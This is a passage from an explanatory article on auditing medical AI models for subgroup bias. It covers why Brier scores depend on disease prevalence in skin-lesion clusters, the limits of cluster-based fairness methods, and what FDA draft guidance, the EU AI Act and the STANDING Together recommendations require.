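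One study found seven clusters in a collection of 9,948 skin-lesion images, and these matched sex and age only weakly. It measured a model's errors in each cluster by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of malignancy and the outcome (1 for malignant, 0 for benign). The study concluded that the model was less reliable in clusters with more malignant lesions, where the Brier score was higher.

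The Brier score depends heavily on how common the disease is, however. If a share p of lesions is malignant, a model that ignored the images and always gave the probability p would have a Brier score of p(1 − p). This makes a useful comparison for four of the clusters:

| Malignant lesions | Model's Brier score | Score from always giving p | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.82 |
| 19% | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.62 |
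| 36% | 0.226 | 0.231 | 0.61 |
| 66% | 0.196 | 0.223 | 0.73 |

Much of the rise in the Brier score therefore comes from the share of malignant lesions. In the cluster with 19% malignant lesions, the model's probabilities were also no better than giving every patient the same probability, which can't be seen from the scores alone.

Training on the clusters helped most of the fairness methods that Masroor and colleagues tested. With the best method, the average AUC gap between demographic groups was 0.067, compared with 0.082 when the same method used demographic labels. With one other method, the gap grew from 0.095 to 0.106.

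They also prove that a model's average loss for a demographic group can't exceed its loss on the worst cluster. The proof assumes that every demographic group consists of whole clusters, but in their data each cluster contained both men and women. The model could therefore do badly on women and well on men in every cluster without the gap showing in the cluster averages. Clusters can reveal problems nobody thought to look for, but they can't replace a comparison by sex, age or ethnicity where those labels exist.

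A search through many possible groups will find some where the model seems to perform poorly only by chance, so auditors should check any group they find on new patients. They also need to look at the images, because the group might consist of blurry scans, scans from one machine or patients with an unusual form of the disease.

Auditors can also look for groups on which several good models disagree. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) applied this idea to clinical prediction models. Its results were clearest for a broad group of patients with heart diagnoses and less certain for smaller groups within it. Such disagreement can show where to investigate, but it does not establish that a model is biased or unsafe.

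### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices recommends that manufacturers tell users how a device performs across important groups, including those defined by patient characteristics, site and equipment. It also recommends giving confidence intervals for all performance estimates and, where applicable, repeating the group analysis at each threshold that users can select.

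Several of the draft's other recommendations would help auditors find the cause of a gap. Manufacturers should describe the scanners, imaging protocols and patients in both the training and test data. If a device depends on images from another machine, they should list compatible equipment and acceptable acquisition protocols. They should also describe any uncertainty in the reference diagnoses and tell users about known limitations, such as having few training patients with a rare form of a disease.

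Under the draft, developers may remove faulty training examples if they describe how they did so, but they should process test data only in ways that represent real use. If a hospital will give the model blurry scans, removing such scans from the test set could make the model look better than it will be in practice.

The recommendations in the draft guidance are not binding. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that finalising the guidance was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. Michelle Tarver, the director of the FDA's device centre, was firmer about data than the draft is. According to MedTech Dive, she said that developers are required to train AI on data that reflect the intended patients and should validate it in that population.

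The European Union's AI Act is binding law. Ceross and Zhu point out that it requires high-risk systems to have risk management throughout their life (Article 9) and systematic monitoring after they go on the market (Article 72). The Act also requires sufficiently representative training and test data (Article 10) and instructions that describe performance for specific groups where appropriate (Article 13). Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these rules start applying in August 2027 to AI in medical devices that need approval from an independent body. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying that date to as late as August 2028.

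The STANDING Together recommendations, an international consensus published in 2024, are voluntary and focus on health datasets. Under them, dataset creators should document which groups are included, which are missing and what biases are known. Developers should identify in advance the groups at risk of harm and evaluate the model's performance for each one.

None of these provisions requires developers to separate the causes of a model's uncertainty. A developer could follow the FDA's labelling recommendations by reporting one table of results by age and another by scanner, each with confidence intervals. Those tables might show that the stroke model does worse on young patients and on the new scanner. But if most of the young patients were scanned on the new machine, a hospital still couldn't tell which problem to fix.
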